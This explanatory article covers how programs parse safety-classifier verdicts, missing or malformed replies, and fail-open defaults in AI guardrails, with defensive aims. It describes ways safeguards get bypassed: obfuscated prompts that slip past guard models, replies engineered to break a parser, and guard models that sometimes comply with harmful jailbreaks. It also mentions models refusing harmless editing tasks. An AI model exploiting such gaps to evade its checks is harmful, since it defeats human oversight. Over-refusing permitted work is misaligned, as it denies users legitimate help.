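# Machine-readable verdicts from safety classifiers: parsing, missing answers and fail-open defaults

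## What does a safety classifier return to the software that calls it?

A safety classifier is a model or service that judges whether a message, or an AI system's answer or proposed action, breaks a stated policy. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents put such classifiers around their main model, and another program, rather than a person, usually reads the output. That program needs a verdict, which is the judgement in a form it can act on. The verdict is either allowed or violating, often with the rules that the content breaks or with numerical scores. The gate is the code that lets the content through or stops it, depending on the verdict.

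Many classifiers are guard models, which are language models that write their judgement as text. Code called a parser has to find the verdict in that text before the gate can use it. Other classifiers sit behind a web service that returns the judgement in named fields, which need less parsing.

The most familiar use of a verdict is to block a message, but operators also use verdicts to decide what a person should review. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its classification service, recommends the overall flag for a first decision and the finer scores for logging, audit trails, routing and human-review queues. With agents (language models that run commands, send e-mail or spend money), a gate can approve or refuse each action before it happens. Developers who assemble training data run a classifier over a large set of documents and drop the ones it marks. Researchers who evaluate a model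 count the violating verdicts and report the total as a score. In these last two uses nobody is waiting for an answer, so nobody complains when a verdict is missing, but the dataset or score changes slightly.

### One message, two checks

Suppose a user types into a chatbot that his neighbour's music keeps him awake every night, and asks how to make him stop. The program first sends this message to an input check. If the classifier is Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, the whole reply is one word:

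```
safe
```

The gate passes the message on and the main model writes an answer. Suppose the answer goes wrong and, somewhere after the advice about earplugs, proposes breaking the neighbour's fingers. The program now sends the question and the answer together to an output check, because Llama Guard judges an answer in the context of the question. This time the reply has two lines:

```
unsafe
S1
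```

S1 is the code for violent crimes. The gate withholds the answer and the user sees a stock refusal. The input check correctly passed the question, which was harmless, so only a check on the output could have caught the problem.

This sequence takes three calls to check the input, generate a reply and check the output. OpenAI also offers all three steps in a single call. If a developer adds a moderation setting to the generation request, the response includes verdicts on the input and the output alongside the generated text. This takes less code but weakens the input check, because the main model "still generates normally", as OpenAI puts it, and the program receives the input verdict only after the model has answered. The developer has to review the verdicts before showing the output or acting on it.

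A user objected in *New feature*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that the setting supplies a score but no option to stop the input from running. The same user reported that programs calling the web interface directly receive the verdicts in a different part of the reply from the one documented. This is one person's report, and OpenAI may have fixed the discrepancy since. A program that looked in the documented place would have found no verdict, and its author would have needed to decide beforehand how to interpret a missing one.

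### The forms a verdict takes

Vendors and library maintainers describe their formats in product documentation, which is good evidence of what the software is meant to return but weak evidence of its actual output when something goes wrong.

The tidiest form comes from a hosted service. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the same service, lists an overall flag, a true-or-false value for each of 13 categories of harm, a score for each category, and the type of input (text or image) behind each category. The reply is in JSON, a text format of named fields that most programming languages can read directly. With invented values, and cut down to two categories, the core of it looks like this:

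```json
{
  "flagged": true,
  "categories": {"violence": true, "harassment": false},
  "category_scores": {"violence": 0.91, "harassment": 0.22}
}
```

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the same contents for the model behind the service. The flag is OpenAI's own decision, but an operator can use the scores to make a different one by setting a threshold above which the gate treats content as violating.

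Software between the service and the gate often throws most of this away. Mozilla.ai maintains any-guardrail, a library that puts many classifiers behind one interface, and every classifier in it has to fill the same field, `valid`, with true or false. According to *OpenAI Moderation*, the library's page on this service, the rule is:

valid = false if flagged is true, or if max(s₁, …, s₁₃) > t

Here s₁ to s₁₃ are the category scores and t is a threshold that defaults to 0.5. Because of the "or", the gate stops everything OpenAI flags whatever the value of t, so a caller can use t only to make the gate stricter. The same threshold applies to all 13 categories, so an operator who wants to be strict about sexual content involving minors and relaxed about graphic violence has to use the separate scores, which the library keeps. Mozilla.ai calls the scores calibrated, meaning that about 70% of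 items with a score near 0.7 should be violating, but it lists no benchmark results for the service that would let a reader check this.

Llama Guard's format is much barer. The model reads the conversation inside a template that lists 14 hazard categories, from violent crimes (S1) to abuse of a code interpreter (S14), and writes either `safe` or `unsafe` with the codes of the categories it thinks the content violates. As Mozilla.ai documents it in *Llama Guard*, the library produces no score for this model. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, also writes text in a fixed layout, but it answers three questions:

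```
Harmful request: yes
Response refusal: no
Harmful response: yes
```

The middle line records whether the main model declined the request, which a plain `unsafe` does not show. This is useful because OpenAI warns that a refusal can itself trigger a flag, for example by mentioning the weapon it declines to discuss.

A third group of guard models writes JSON. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, the documentation for the parsing code in the company's guardrails library, gives this as the reply its NemoGuard model should produce for an output check:

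```json
{
  "User Safety": "unsafe",
  "Response Safety": "unsafe",
  "Violated Categories": "category1, category2"
}
```

For an input check the middle field drops out. On the screen this resembles OpenAI's reply, but the two come about differently. A caller of OpenAI's service receives an object with fields that the service defines. NemoGuard writes its braces and quotation marks one token at a time, the way it would write a sentence, and a language model can leave out a bracket or add a friendly remark after the last one. (Constrained decoding, which restricts the model at each step to tokens that fit the format, is the usual remedy for that.)

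NVIDIA's parsers then turn the reply into a sequence whose first element is true or false, but the meaning of true varies between tools. In OpenAI's reply it means that the content is bad, while in any-guardrail's `valid` it means that the content is fine. NVIDIA documents contradictory conventions for one of its functions, `is_content_safe`. The description of the return value has true for safe content, but a note a few lines earlier has true for unsafe content. A developer who builds a gate on the wrong convention will let through the content it should stop.

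All the formats so far assume that the vendor has fixed the list of harms. With gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI, the caller writes the policy and the model judges content against it. The model reasons in text before it answers, so a reply might run:

```
The policy forbids advice on entering a building without the
owner's consent. The user asks about a lock on his own flat.
SAFE
```

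The last word of the model's output is the verdict. The any-guardrail library chose the labels `SAFE` and `VIOLATION`. As Mozilla.ai explains in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the library appends a short instruction to the caller's policy, telling the model to end with one or the other. A different caller could ask for different words. The parser therefore has to match the prompt, and parsing can break when somebody edits either.

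Finally, a program can skip the text and read a probability. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, and ordinarily the software picks one token and discards the rest of that information. A caller with access to the probabilities can look at the position where the verdict belongs and compute

s = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

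If the model gives `unsafe` a probability of 0.31 and `safe` 0.62, then s is 0.33. The written verdict would be `safe`, but the score shows that the model was far from certain, and an operator with a threshold of 0.3 would stop the message. The method is attractive mainly because it gives operators a number they can set a threshold on, which the model's written format lacks.

The division can give a misleading score when neither label is likely. Suppose the model is about to write an apology instead of a verdict, and gives `unsafe` a probability of 0.001 and `safe` 0.004. Then s is 0.2, which looks like a fairly confident pass, although the model placed 99.5% of its probability on text that wasn't a verdict. A program that uses this score needs to check that the two probabilities add up to nearly 1 before it divides. The method is also less suited to models that reason before writing the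 label, because the label's probability then tends to reflect that reasoning and will often be close to 0 or 1. Mozilla.ai leaves the score empty for gpt-oss-safeguard, on the grounds that the model gives a discrete verdict and no calibrated probability.

### Three states and a field with room for two

The apology in that last example is neither an allowed verdict nor a violating one. A gate therefore faces three states: allowed, violating, and no usable verdict. The third covers a malformed reply, where something arrives but the parser can't read a verdict in it with certainty, and an absent verdict, where an error, a timeout or an outage means that nothing has arrived by the time the gate must act. The gate itself has only two exits (holding content for a person counts as stopping it, at least for the user who is waiting):

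- g(allowed) = pass
- g(violating) = stop
- g(no usable verdict) = ?

The first two lines follow from the meaning of the words, but somebody has to choose the third. A gate *fails open* if it lets the content or action through when there is no usable verdict, and *fails closed* if it stops or holds it. If nobody chooses, the code still does one or the other, depending on how the programmer happened to write it.

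A true-or-false field can't represent a missing verdict, because it has no third value. The any-guardrail library handles this differently for its two guard models. For Llama Guard, `valid` is false when the reply contains the word "unsafe" and true otherwise, so an empty reply or an apology marks the content as valid. For gpt-oss-safeguard, `valid` is false when the parser finds no verdict, and the library also records `parse_failure` in a field for extras. The same field therefore fails open for one model and closed for the other, and a developer who swaps models without reading both models' documentation changes the default without knowing it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, callers can see that the verdict was missing, but only if they check the extras.

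NVIDIA's code for another of its guard models, which labels content `harmful` or `unharmful`, includes a helper that returns `harmful` if it can't extract a value. This fails closed, but nobody downstream can tell a real `harmful` verdict from a parsing failure. OpenAI's sample code instead raises an error when the flag is missing from the reply, which leaves the caller to handle the missing verdict.

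That keeps the third state separate from the other two, and whoever writes the error handler has to decide what happens to the content.

Merging the states also makes error rates harder to interpret. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, Mozilla.ai reports a false-positive rate of 43.9% for *gpt-oss-safeguard* and 12.6% for *Llama Guard*. The tables give the threshold as "native-valid", which suggests the test scored the `valid` field. If so, every unreadable reply from gpt-oss-safeguard counted as a false block, and an unreadable reply from Llama Guard usually counted as a correct pass. Most of the gap may well come from real differences in how the models classify the prompts, but the published figures don't separate the two causes.

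The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance for developers, has a short page on the general problem. OWASP's *Fail Securely* gives three possible outcomes for any security mechanism: allow, disallow and exception. Its advice is that a failure should follow the same path as disallowing. The example concerns administrator rights: a programmer sets `isAdmin` to true, runs some code that may fail, and only then checks the user's role, so that a failure leaves the user an administrator. The same mistake in a gate looks like this:

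```python
allowed = True
try:
    allowed = (classify(message) == "safe")
except Exception as error:
    log(error)
```

If the classifier is unreachable, `classify` raises an error before the program can update `allowed`, which keeps its initial value of `True`. The program logs the error but still shows the user the unchecked content. Changing the first line to `allowed = False` makes the gate fail closed.

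OWASP also warns about errors outside the security mechanism that affect whether the application calls it. In a chatbot, the code that assembles the conversation for the classifier might crash, and a general error handler might then call the main model anyway. The gate's safe default would not apply because the gate would never run.

### From file permissions to the OWASP Top Ten

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, which the paper credits to E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Nobody has access by default, and the protection mechanism identifies the conditions under which someone gets it.

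They argue that a bug in a mechanism that grants permission explicitly tends to refuse somebody, which people notice quickly, whereas a bug in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let somebody in, which normal use may never expose. Software can read Llama Guard's reply in either way. "Pass only if the reply is exactly `safe`" grants permission, and "stop if the reply contains `unsafe`" lists an exclusion. Suppose an update changes the labels to `ok` and `violating`. The permission version blocks everyone, and the operator hears about it within minutes. The exclusion version passes everything, so the number of flagged messages drops to zero, which can look like an improvement in users' behaviour.

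The analogy with access control has limits. Access control starts from a list of people authorized to see a file, whereas a public chatbot is built on the assumption that nearly everyone may ask nearly anything. Saltzer and Schroeder also counted denial of use as one of three kinds of security violation, alongside unauthorized reading and unauthorized changes, so by their account a check that an attacker can force to block everyone is a security problem. They presented their principles as warnings and said these were not absolute rules.

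"Failing open" has an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software and hardware flaws maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Pascal Meunier of Purdue University submitted the entry in January 2008, and a revision that September added "Failing Open" to its title. *CWE-636* defines the weakness as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options, and cites Saltzer and Schroeder. This definition covers more than a gate that opens when it gets no verdict. A pipeline that switches to a weaker classifier during an outage would also fit, even though it still obtains a verdict.

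MITRE says designers let products fail open because they want them to "fail functional", which saves administration and support costs but gives administrators a false sense of security. One of its examples is a network switch, which normally sends traffic only to the intended machine. When the switch's address table overflows, it may start broadcasting traffic to every machine, including an eavesdropper's, and an attacker can cause the overflow on purpose. A safety classifier is open to the same kind of attack if a user can write a message that reliably breaks its reply. MITRE noted in 2008 that there were few public examples because design flaws are hard to fix and people rarely report them, so a short list of known cases is poor evidence that the problem is rare.

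OWASP's Top Ten, a list of the main security risks for web applications, covered the subject as early as 2004. MITRE places CWE-636 in that edition's category A7, Improper Error Handling. The 2025 edition, which OWASP lists as current, covers it in category A10, Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), an article by a company that sells training in secure programming, describes A10 as one of two new entries. It recommends failing closed for transactions but grants that failing open is useful where keeping a system running matters a great deal.

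MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*, based on the November 2025 release candidate, lists the 24 weaknesses in the category, including CWE-636. Several of the others also describe a gate fairly well, although the category covers web applications in general and was not written with guard models in mind. They are an unchecked return value, an unexpected status code and a missing default case. A gate has a missing default case when its code has a branch for `safe` and a branch for `unsafe` but none for any other reply.

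## How does a program turn the reply into a decision?

A program may search the classifier's reply for a keyword, check whether it exactly matches a label, take a value from a JSON field, compare the probabilities of two label tokens, or compare a score with a threshold. With any of these methods, the program can make the wrong decision even when the reply contains a verdict that a person would easily understand.

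### Six replies, four parsers

The differences are easiest to see with very simple parsers. Here are four:

- **Contains "safe"** passes the content if those four letters occur anywhere in the reply, and otherwise stops it.
- **Contains "unsafe"** stops the content if that word occurs anywhere, and otherwise passes it. The any-guardrail library reads Llama Guard's replies this way.
- **Exact first line** passes on `safe`, stops on `unsafe`, and reports no verdict if the first line is anything else.
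- **Strict JSON** reads the reply as a JSON object and looks for `safe` or `unsafe` in the field `User Safety`. It reports no verdict if the JSON is incomplete or the field holds something else.

The replies in this table are invented, and the results follow from the rules by hand.

| Reply | Contains "safe" | Contains "unsafe" | Exact first line | Strict JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `safe` | pass | pass | pass | no verdict |
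| `unsafe`, then `S1` on the next line | pass (wrong) | stop | stop | no verdict |
| two blank lines, then `unsafe` | pass (wrong) | stop | no verdict | no verdict |
| `This is not safe` | pass (wrong) | pass (wrong) | no verdict | no verdict |
| `No, this violates the policy` | stop | pass (wrong) | no verdict | no verdict |
| `{"User Safety": "unsafe", "Viol` | pass (wrong) | stop | no verdict | no verdict |

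Five of the six replies report a violation. The search for "safe" passes four of them and stops the other, "No, this violates the policy", only because it doesn't contain that word. It would stop "No violation found" for the same reason.

Searching the reply for "unsafe" works only if the reply is a label rather than a sentence. That may be good enough for a guard model trained to write one of two labels. It is less reliable with a general chat model asked to act as a judge, which may well answer in a sentence.

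The exact comparison makes no wrong decisions here, but it can read only two of the six replies. The verdict in the third row is clear, but the comparison misses it because two blank lines come first. Removing blank space from the start of the reply fixes this at no risk, and a developer might also ignore capitalization and a final full stop. Each further relaxation makes the parser more like a keyword search.

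The strict JSON parser can't read any of the replies. The first five come from models that don't write JSON, so it is the wrong parser for them. The last is JSON that was cut off, perhaps because the model reached its length limit. It still contains the word "unsafe", but a keyword search is a risky fallback for broken JSON. If the reply had been cut off a little earlier, at `{"User Safety": "`, a program that converts the text to lower case and looks for "safe" would find it in the field name and pass the content.

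### A keyword parser in use

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library of checks for chatbots, includes a keyword parser called `is_content_safe`. Developers can write their own parser instead, but NVIDIA's *Content Safety*, the user guide to these checks, offers this one ready-made. NVIDIA documents its rules in this order:

1. If the reply contains "safe", the content is safe.
2. If it contains "unsafe" or "yes", the content is unsafe.
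3. If it contains "no", the content is safe.

A program that applied these rules from top to bottom, and searched for letters rather than whole words, would let through everything labelled `unsafe`, because that label contains "safe" and so satisfies rule 1. A single test with a violating message would expose the mistake, so the code that NVIDIA ships presumably looks for "unsafe" first or compares whole words. But the documentation doesn't give the order of the tests, so a developer who copies the rules into another program as listed may reproduce the mistake.

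The program wrongly classifies two replies from the table as safe verdicts, whatever order it checks the rules in. "This is not safe" contains "safe", and "No, this violates the policy" contains "no". Neither contains "unsafe" or "yes", so no matching rule returns an unsafe verdict.

The sample prompt that NVIDIA pairs with this parser makes such clashes more likely. The prompt is for ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google. It asks whether a message violates any of four principles, and tells the model to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then to reason step by step. A model that follows these instructions might write:

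```
Yes. The user wants instructions that would not be safe to give.
```

The "Yes" in this reply gives a verdict of unsafe under rule 2, but the word "safe" gives a verdict of safe under rule 1. If the parser matches letters rather than whole words, the "no" inside "not" also gives a verdict of safe under rule 3. A parser that checked only the first word would get the right answer, because the prompt specifies that the answer comes first.

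A limit on reply length may have hidden this problem for a while. In version 0.18.0 of the library, NVIDIA's code allowed the guard model only three tokens by default, enough for "Yes" and little else. The current default is 1,024 tokens, according to NVIDIA, and some models need more because they reason before they answer. A keyword search that used to cover one or two words may now cover several paragraphs.

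NVIDIA doesn't document what `is_content_safe` returns for a reply that matches none of the rules. The closest statement in the guide is that the parser "typically" treats empty replies as unsafe.

Other labels have the same overlap in the opposite direction. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, a guard model that can reason before it answers, labels harmless content `unharmful`. In NVIDIA's *Content Safety with Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B*, a reply to a harmless exchange looks like this:

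```
Prompt harm: unharmful
Response harm: unharmful
```

A search for "harmful" would match both lines and block the exchange. Users will at least report permitted content being blocked, whereas a careless search for `safe` also matches `unsafe` and so misses violations. NVIDIA's separate parser for this model extracts the value of each field. A simpler remedy is to choose labels that don't contain each other. For example, the topic check described in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library*, an overview of the built-in checks, prompts its model to answer `on-topic` or `off-topic`.

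### When "yes" means the opposite

A parser can find the right word and still reverse the verdict, because the meaning of "yes" depends on the question in the prompt. NeMo Guardrails has several checks that ask a language model a yes-or-no question, and "yes" means the content is acceptable in some checks and unacceptable in others. Even functions with similar names can interpret the word in opposite ways. Databricks' *Safety judge & scorer* describes `is_safe`, a function for evaluating a model's answers, which returns "yes" for safe content, while NVIDIA's `is_content_safe` treats "yes" as a sign of a violation.

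| Check | Question | Meaning of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA `self_check_input` | Would this message make a model break moderation policies? | violating |
| NVIDIA `self_check_output` | Is this answer illegal, unethical or harmful? | violating |
| NVIDIA `self_check_facts` | Does the evidence support this answer? | accurate |
| NVIDIA `self_check_hallucination` | Does this answer agree with other answers to the same query? | not a hallucination |
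| Databricks `is_safe` | Is this content safe? | allowed |

The hallucination check is probably the easiest to get wrong, since its name suggests that "yes" means a hallucination. It generates extra answers to the user's query (two by default) and asks whether the original answer agrees with them, so "yes" counts in the answer's favour.

For the fact check, NVIDIA reuses `is_content_safe` and inverts the result. Suppose a chatbot has answered a question about a report, and the report supports the answer:

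1. The model that checks the answer replies "yes".
2. `is_content_safe` takes "yes" as a violation and returns false.
3. The fact check inverts this, which gives an accuracy of 1.0.
4. The gate refuses answers with an accuracy below 0.5, so it shows this one.

Without the inversion, the accuracy would be 0. The gate would block answers that the evidence supports and show unsupported ones.

These steps assume that false means unsafe. NVIDIA's documentation of the function is contradictory on this point, but the code that calls it in version 0.18.0 confirms the assumption for that version. It names the first returned value `is_safe` and stores it in a field called `allowed`. Later in the same file, a short function for output checks inverts `allowed`, because the next part of the program treats true as "block". This part of the code is correct, but anyone who edits it has to keep track of whether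 true means "allow" or "block" at each step.

NVIDIA later changed the design in version 0.24.0, which removed the implicit conversions from true, false and numbers, according to the company's *Release Notes*. Checks now return a named outcome (allow, block or transform), and the code that receives it must read the name. This should prevent mix-ups between the check and the gate, although the parser still has to interpret the "yes" correctly.

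Databricks' function has a further trap for Python programmers. Its result is the text "yes" or "no", and Python treats any text that isn't empty as true. So this code shows every answer:

```python
if is_safe(content=answer).value:
    show(answer)
```

The program needs to test whether the value equals "yes".

How long such a mistake goes unnoticed depends on how much traffic the check gets. If a public chatbot's input check reverses its verdicts, it blocks nearly every harmless message and somebody complains within minutes. NVIDIA's fact check runs only when a developer has switched it on for a particular kind of answer, so a reversal there could go unnoticed for much longer.

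### Reading the right field

JSON tells the program where the verdict is, provided that the program asks for the right field. Take the user with the noisy neighbour, whose question was harmless and whose chatbot proposed breaking fingers. For the output check, NVIDIA's NemoGuard model should reply:

```json
{
  "User Safety": "safe",
  "Response Safety": "unsafe",
  "Violated Categories": "Violence"
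}
```

In this example, a program that reads `User Safety` passes the violent answer. If another user asks for help with an assault and the chatbot declines, the values are reversed and the same program blocks the refusal. Both of the classifier's replies are valid JSON, so the parser raises no error.

Field names also differ between components from the same company. The example above follows the documentation of the parsers in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. Another NVIDIA component, which sits between an agent and its model, reads the list of harms from a field called `Safety Categories`. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the function that extracts this list returns an empty list both when the content is safe and when it can't parse the reply. This doesn't affect a gate that acts on the overall verdict. But some operators block only certain categories, and if parsing fails, their gate would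 receive an empty list and could pass content that the model had labelled `unsafe`.

The layout can even depend on the verdict. *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the French AI company Mistral's guide to its moderation service, gives a sample reply for each outcome. When a request passes, the scores are in an object called `categories`, inside a list, but when the service blocks it, they are in an object called `decisions`, under an extra level called `results`. If a developer tests only with harmless messages, the code will miss the scores of blocked requests, and any scores the program records for later analysis will leave them out.

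### Comparing label probabilities

A program with access to token probabilities can ignore the reply's text and compare the probabilities of the labels directly. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unread or Unenforced?* with two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They studied attacks that disguise a harmful request, for example by putting invisible characters between the letters, to find out whether the guard fails to detect the harmful content or detects it and still answers `safe`. They ran the guard once per prompt, looked at the position where the verdict belongs, and counted the prompt as blocked if `unsafe` scored higher than `safe`.

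One of the two guards writes two newlines before its verdict, but the label probabilities were at first read at the very start of the reply. Although both labels had almost no probability there, one was still slightly ahead, and the decision depends only on which label is more probable. As a result, the measured block rate was zero for a guard that blocks almost everything.

Here is an example of how this can happen, using invented numbers. As before, s is the share of the label probability that belongs to `unsafe`, and m is the total probability of both labels.

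| Position | P(newline) | P(safe) | P(unsafe) | s | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start of the reply | 0.999 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| where the verdict is | almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At the start of the reply, s looks plausible and only m shows that something is wrong, as with the guard model that was about to output an apology.

Zhang and colleagues now report the mean of m for every run, and treat a value away from 1 as a format failure rather than a finding. They also found that spaces matter, because many language models have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front of it, each with its own probability. The program has to look up the token that the model would write at that point, which means attaching the space to the label and not to the text before it.

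A gate has to check m for each message, not just the mean. If 20 replies in 1,000 have the wrong format, the mean of m is still about 0.98, but the gate has made 20 decisions based on noise. Checking m doesn't detect reversed labels, because m stays near 1 whichever label the program treats as the violation.

The faulty result would have been easy to believe, because a guard that recognises an attack but blocks none of it was one of the two things the researchers were looking for. Some zeros also seem to be real. When the researchers wrote harmful prompts in fullwidth characters, the wide versions of Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting, WildGuard blocked 0 of 100 and Llama Guard 3 blocked 85. The paper mentions the reading error in its methods but gives no figures for the faulty run. This single reported case shows that careful people can make the error, but not how common it is.

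### Scores and thresholds

The any-guardrail library blocks everything that OpenAI's service flags, so a caller's own threshold can only block additional content. An operator who raises the threshold to reduce false blocks may see little change and wrongly conclude that the setting is broken. *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail Usage*, Mozilla.ai's tutorial, calls OpenAI's flag "conservative", meaning that borderline content often gets through, and suggests a lower threshold for operators who want to block more.

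Mistral lets the caller set a threshold between 0 and 1 for each category. A lower threshold is stricter, and a threshold of 1 disables the category because no score can exceed 1. A developer could easily mistake 1 for the strictest setting.

A disabled category also looks reassuring in the reply. In Mistral's sample of a blocked request, the entry for violence is:

```json
"violence_and_threats": {"threshold": 1.0, "score": 0.0, "violated": false}
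```

With that threshold, `violated` would presumably also be false for a score of 0.97. Here `false` means that the gate was not enforcing the category, and a program that reads only this field can't distinguish this case from one where the classifier found the content harmless.

Mistral's sample request sets thresholds for sexual content and self-harm, and leaves the option to ignore other categories switched off. If the sample reply belongs to that request, violence and hate speech, which the request doesn't mention, got a threshold of 1 although nobody disabled them. Mistral doesn't explain this, and the samples may not match. A developer who depends on those categories should set thresholds for them explicitly.

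A threshold can also go out of date when the provider updates the classifier. Mistral says that it chose its thresholds for the best performance on an internal test set, that it plans to keep improving the model, and that custom policies based on scores may need recalibration. Suppose an operator picks 0.3 because harmless messages rarely score above 0.25. If an update raises those messages' scores to 0.35, the gate starts blocking them. An update could also lower the scores of violating messages from 0.4 to 0.28, and the gate would start passing them. The replies would otherwise look the same. OpenAI's library uses the latest version of the classifier by default, but a caller can request a dated version, which keeps the scores comparable until the operator changes versions.

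### Blocks that arrive as errors

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, runs both the classifier and the gate. Its filter assigns content a severity level (safe, low, medium or high) for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and blocks content at or above the configured level. The developer's program then has to detect the block, and Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* documents two quite different signals for it.

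If the filter blocks the user's prompt, the request fails with HTTP status 400. (Every reply on the web carries a status code, in which 200 means success and 400 means that something was wrong with the request.) Shortened, the reply is:

```json
"error": {
  "message": "The response was filtered",
  "param": "prompt",
  "code": "content_filter",
  "status": 400
}
```

If the prompt passes and the filter blocks the model's answer, the status is 200. The signal is in `finish_reason`, the field that normally records why the model stopped writing:

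```json
"choices": [
  {"text": "", "index": 0, "finish_reason": "content_filter"}
]
```

A program that checks only the status code treats this as a success. It may then show the user an empty message or part of an answer, since Microsoft warns that longer answers can occasionally come back incomplete. Testing for any value other than `stop` would also be wrong, because an answer that reaches its length limit normally returns `length`.

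A program can't tell from the 400 status alone that the filter blocked a prompt, because ordinary mistakes in a request, such as a missing field, return the same status. It has to check `code`. Searching the message for keywords doesn't help, because the message mentions a filtered "response" even though the filter blocked the prompt. In many programming languages, the error also interrupts the program's normal flow. Microsoft's sample for .NET, its platform for building applications, sends the request inside a block of code that catches every kind of error and prints the message. This is fine for a demonstration, but in a real product the same handler would also receive network failures and wrong passwords. If it retried the request after every error, it would keep sending a prompt that the filter had already rejected.

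Other services use different status codes. Mistral returns 403 when one of its guardrails blocks a request. That code usually means the caller lacks permission, so an engineer who sees it in a log might first check the account's access key.

A program can request several answers from Azure at once, and each answer then has its own `finish_reason`. In one of Microsoft's samples, the first answer ends with `length` and the second with `content_filter`. A program that checks only the first but displays both misses the block. When the service streams an answer, sending it in pieces as the model writes it, the `finish_reason` comes in the last piece. By then the user may have read the earlier pieces, and the program can only remove them from the screen or add a notice. An ordinary `stop` doesn't prove that the filter approved the answer, since Azure also completes requests when the filter has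 failed to run.

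## What happens when the reply contains no verdict?

A guard model writes its reply one token at a time, and its training makes a verdict likely but not certain. It may answer the message instead of classifying it, refuse to discuss it, or stop before reaching a verdict. It may also leave out a field or use a label that the parser doesn't recognize. The parser still has to return a result to the gate, so its default determines whether the content passes.

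Several papers report how often replies were unreadable, but they rarely separate the causes. Only the first cause below has a measured rate for guard models.

### Guard models that answer the message

Many guard models are chat models further trained to classify content. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found two that sometimes replied as chat models instead of classifying the content.

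The study covered ten publicly available guard models, including versions of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The test set had 1,445 English prompts. A guard should refuse 935 of them, most of which came from public collections of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). The other 510 were harmless. Each model received each prompt once and could write up to 128 tokens per reply.

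NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B wrote a conversational answer instead of a verdict in 13.6% of its responses, and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. If these percentages refer to the whole test set, they equal about 197 and 160 replies. In some of these replies, the guard model complied with a harmful request instead of flagging it.

The two percentages are estimates, because Young used a program to find long, conversational replies and checked only a sample by hand. They also cover responses in general, so the rate for harmful prompts alone could differ.

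The wording of the instructions may matter too. In a separate test with seven prompt templates, the parser couldn't read 13–21% of Nemotron's replies as either class. Young attributes this to instructions in a format the model wasn't trained on. However, one of the templates was in Nemotron's own style, and the study gives no separate rate for it. Young suspects that the safety training was too weak to override the underlying chat model's default behavior, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

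Young considers this failure worse than an ordinary missed violation because the guard produces new harmful content. But a typical gate reads the guard's reply without showing it to anyone, so I think the damage there comes from the missing verdict.

The reply's text becomes a problem if a program stores or displays it. For example, the any-guardrail library keeps WildGuard's whole reply in a field called `explanation`.

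### How the study scored unreadable replies

Young's parser looks for each model's own format and for words that suggest refusal or permission. It labels anything else "unknown". A conversational answer could therefore count as permission if it happened to contain a word that suggests permission.

The study doesn't state how it scored the unknown replies, but its figures suggest that they counted as errors. It defines accuracy as the share of prompts for which the classification matched the expected one, and "unknown" never matches. For two of the models, Young also reports how often they gave the wrong verdict. Subtracting the correct and the wrong verdicts from 100% leaves a remainder:

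| Model | Prompts | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | harmful | 49.9% | 12.5% | 37.6% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | harmless | 65.7% | 25.7% | 8.6% |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community version) | harmful | 4.5% | 88.1% | 7.4% |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community version) | harmless | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

If the remainder consists of unknown replies, both models failed to give a readable verdict far more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. For Granite, the remainder would be about 396 replies. Only about 160 were conversational answers, so most of its unreadable replies would have had some other cause.

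This is an inference from rounded figures in a paper whose numbers are sometimes inconsistent. For instance, the sources Young lists for the test set add up to 1,545 prompts rather than 1,445. Most of the harmful prompts were also jailbreaks, which may confuse a guard more than an ordinary abusive message.

### Refusals to judge

Companies train chat models to decline harmful requests, so a chat model used as a judge may refuse to discuss the content it should classify. There seems to be no published refusal rate for guard models. The closest evidence comes from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), in which some language models refused to edit human-written posts containing hate speech or other offensive material, although the editing task was harmless. If judges react in the same way, they will mainly refuse to classify content that breaks the policy.

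Refusals are also hard to recognise automatically. That study used a second language model to find them because it worked better than keyword matching.

*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening layer for AI agents that design genomes. Its parser checks each reply against a list of phrases. If the reply contains one of them and has no opening curly bracket, the parser records `refused_to_engage` and assigns no verdict. The permitted verdicts are `allow`, `flag` and `refuse`, so the parser needs to distinguish a `refuse` verdict, which is a judgement about the design, from a reply such as "I refuse to assess this sequence", which gives no judgement.

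This works only if the list of refusal phrases is complete. When no phrase matches, the parser looks for JSON, and if that gives no verdict, it searches for the words "refuse", "flag" and "allow", in that order. If the classifier declines to engage in wording that isn't on the list, the parser could then return a verdict of `refuse`. That error at least stops the design, but it hides the fact that the classifier made no judgement.

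### Replies that end too early or never end

Every program limits the length of a reply, and a guard model may reach the limit before it writes the verdict. Older versions of NVIDIA's library set a default limit of three tokens, which would cut off a JSON reply inside the name of its first field unless the developer had raised the limit.

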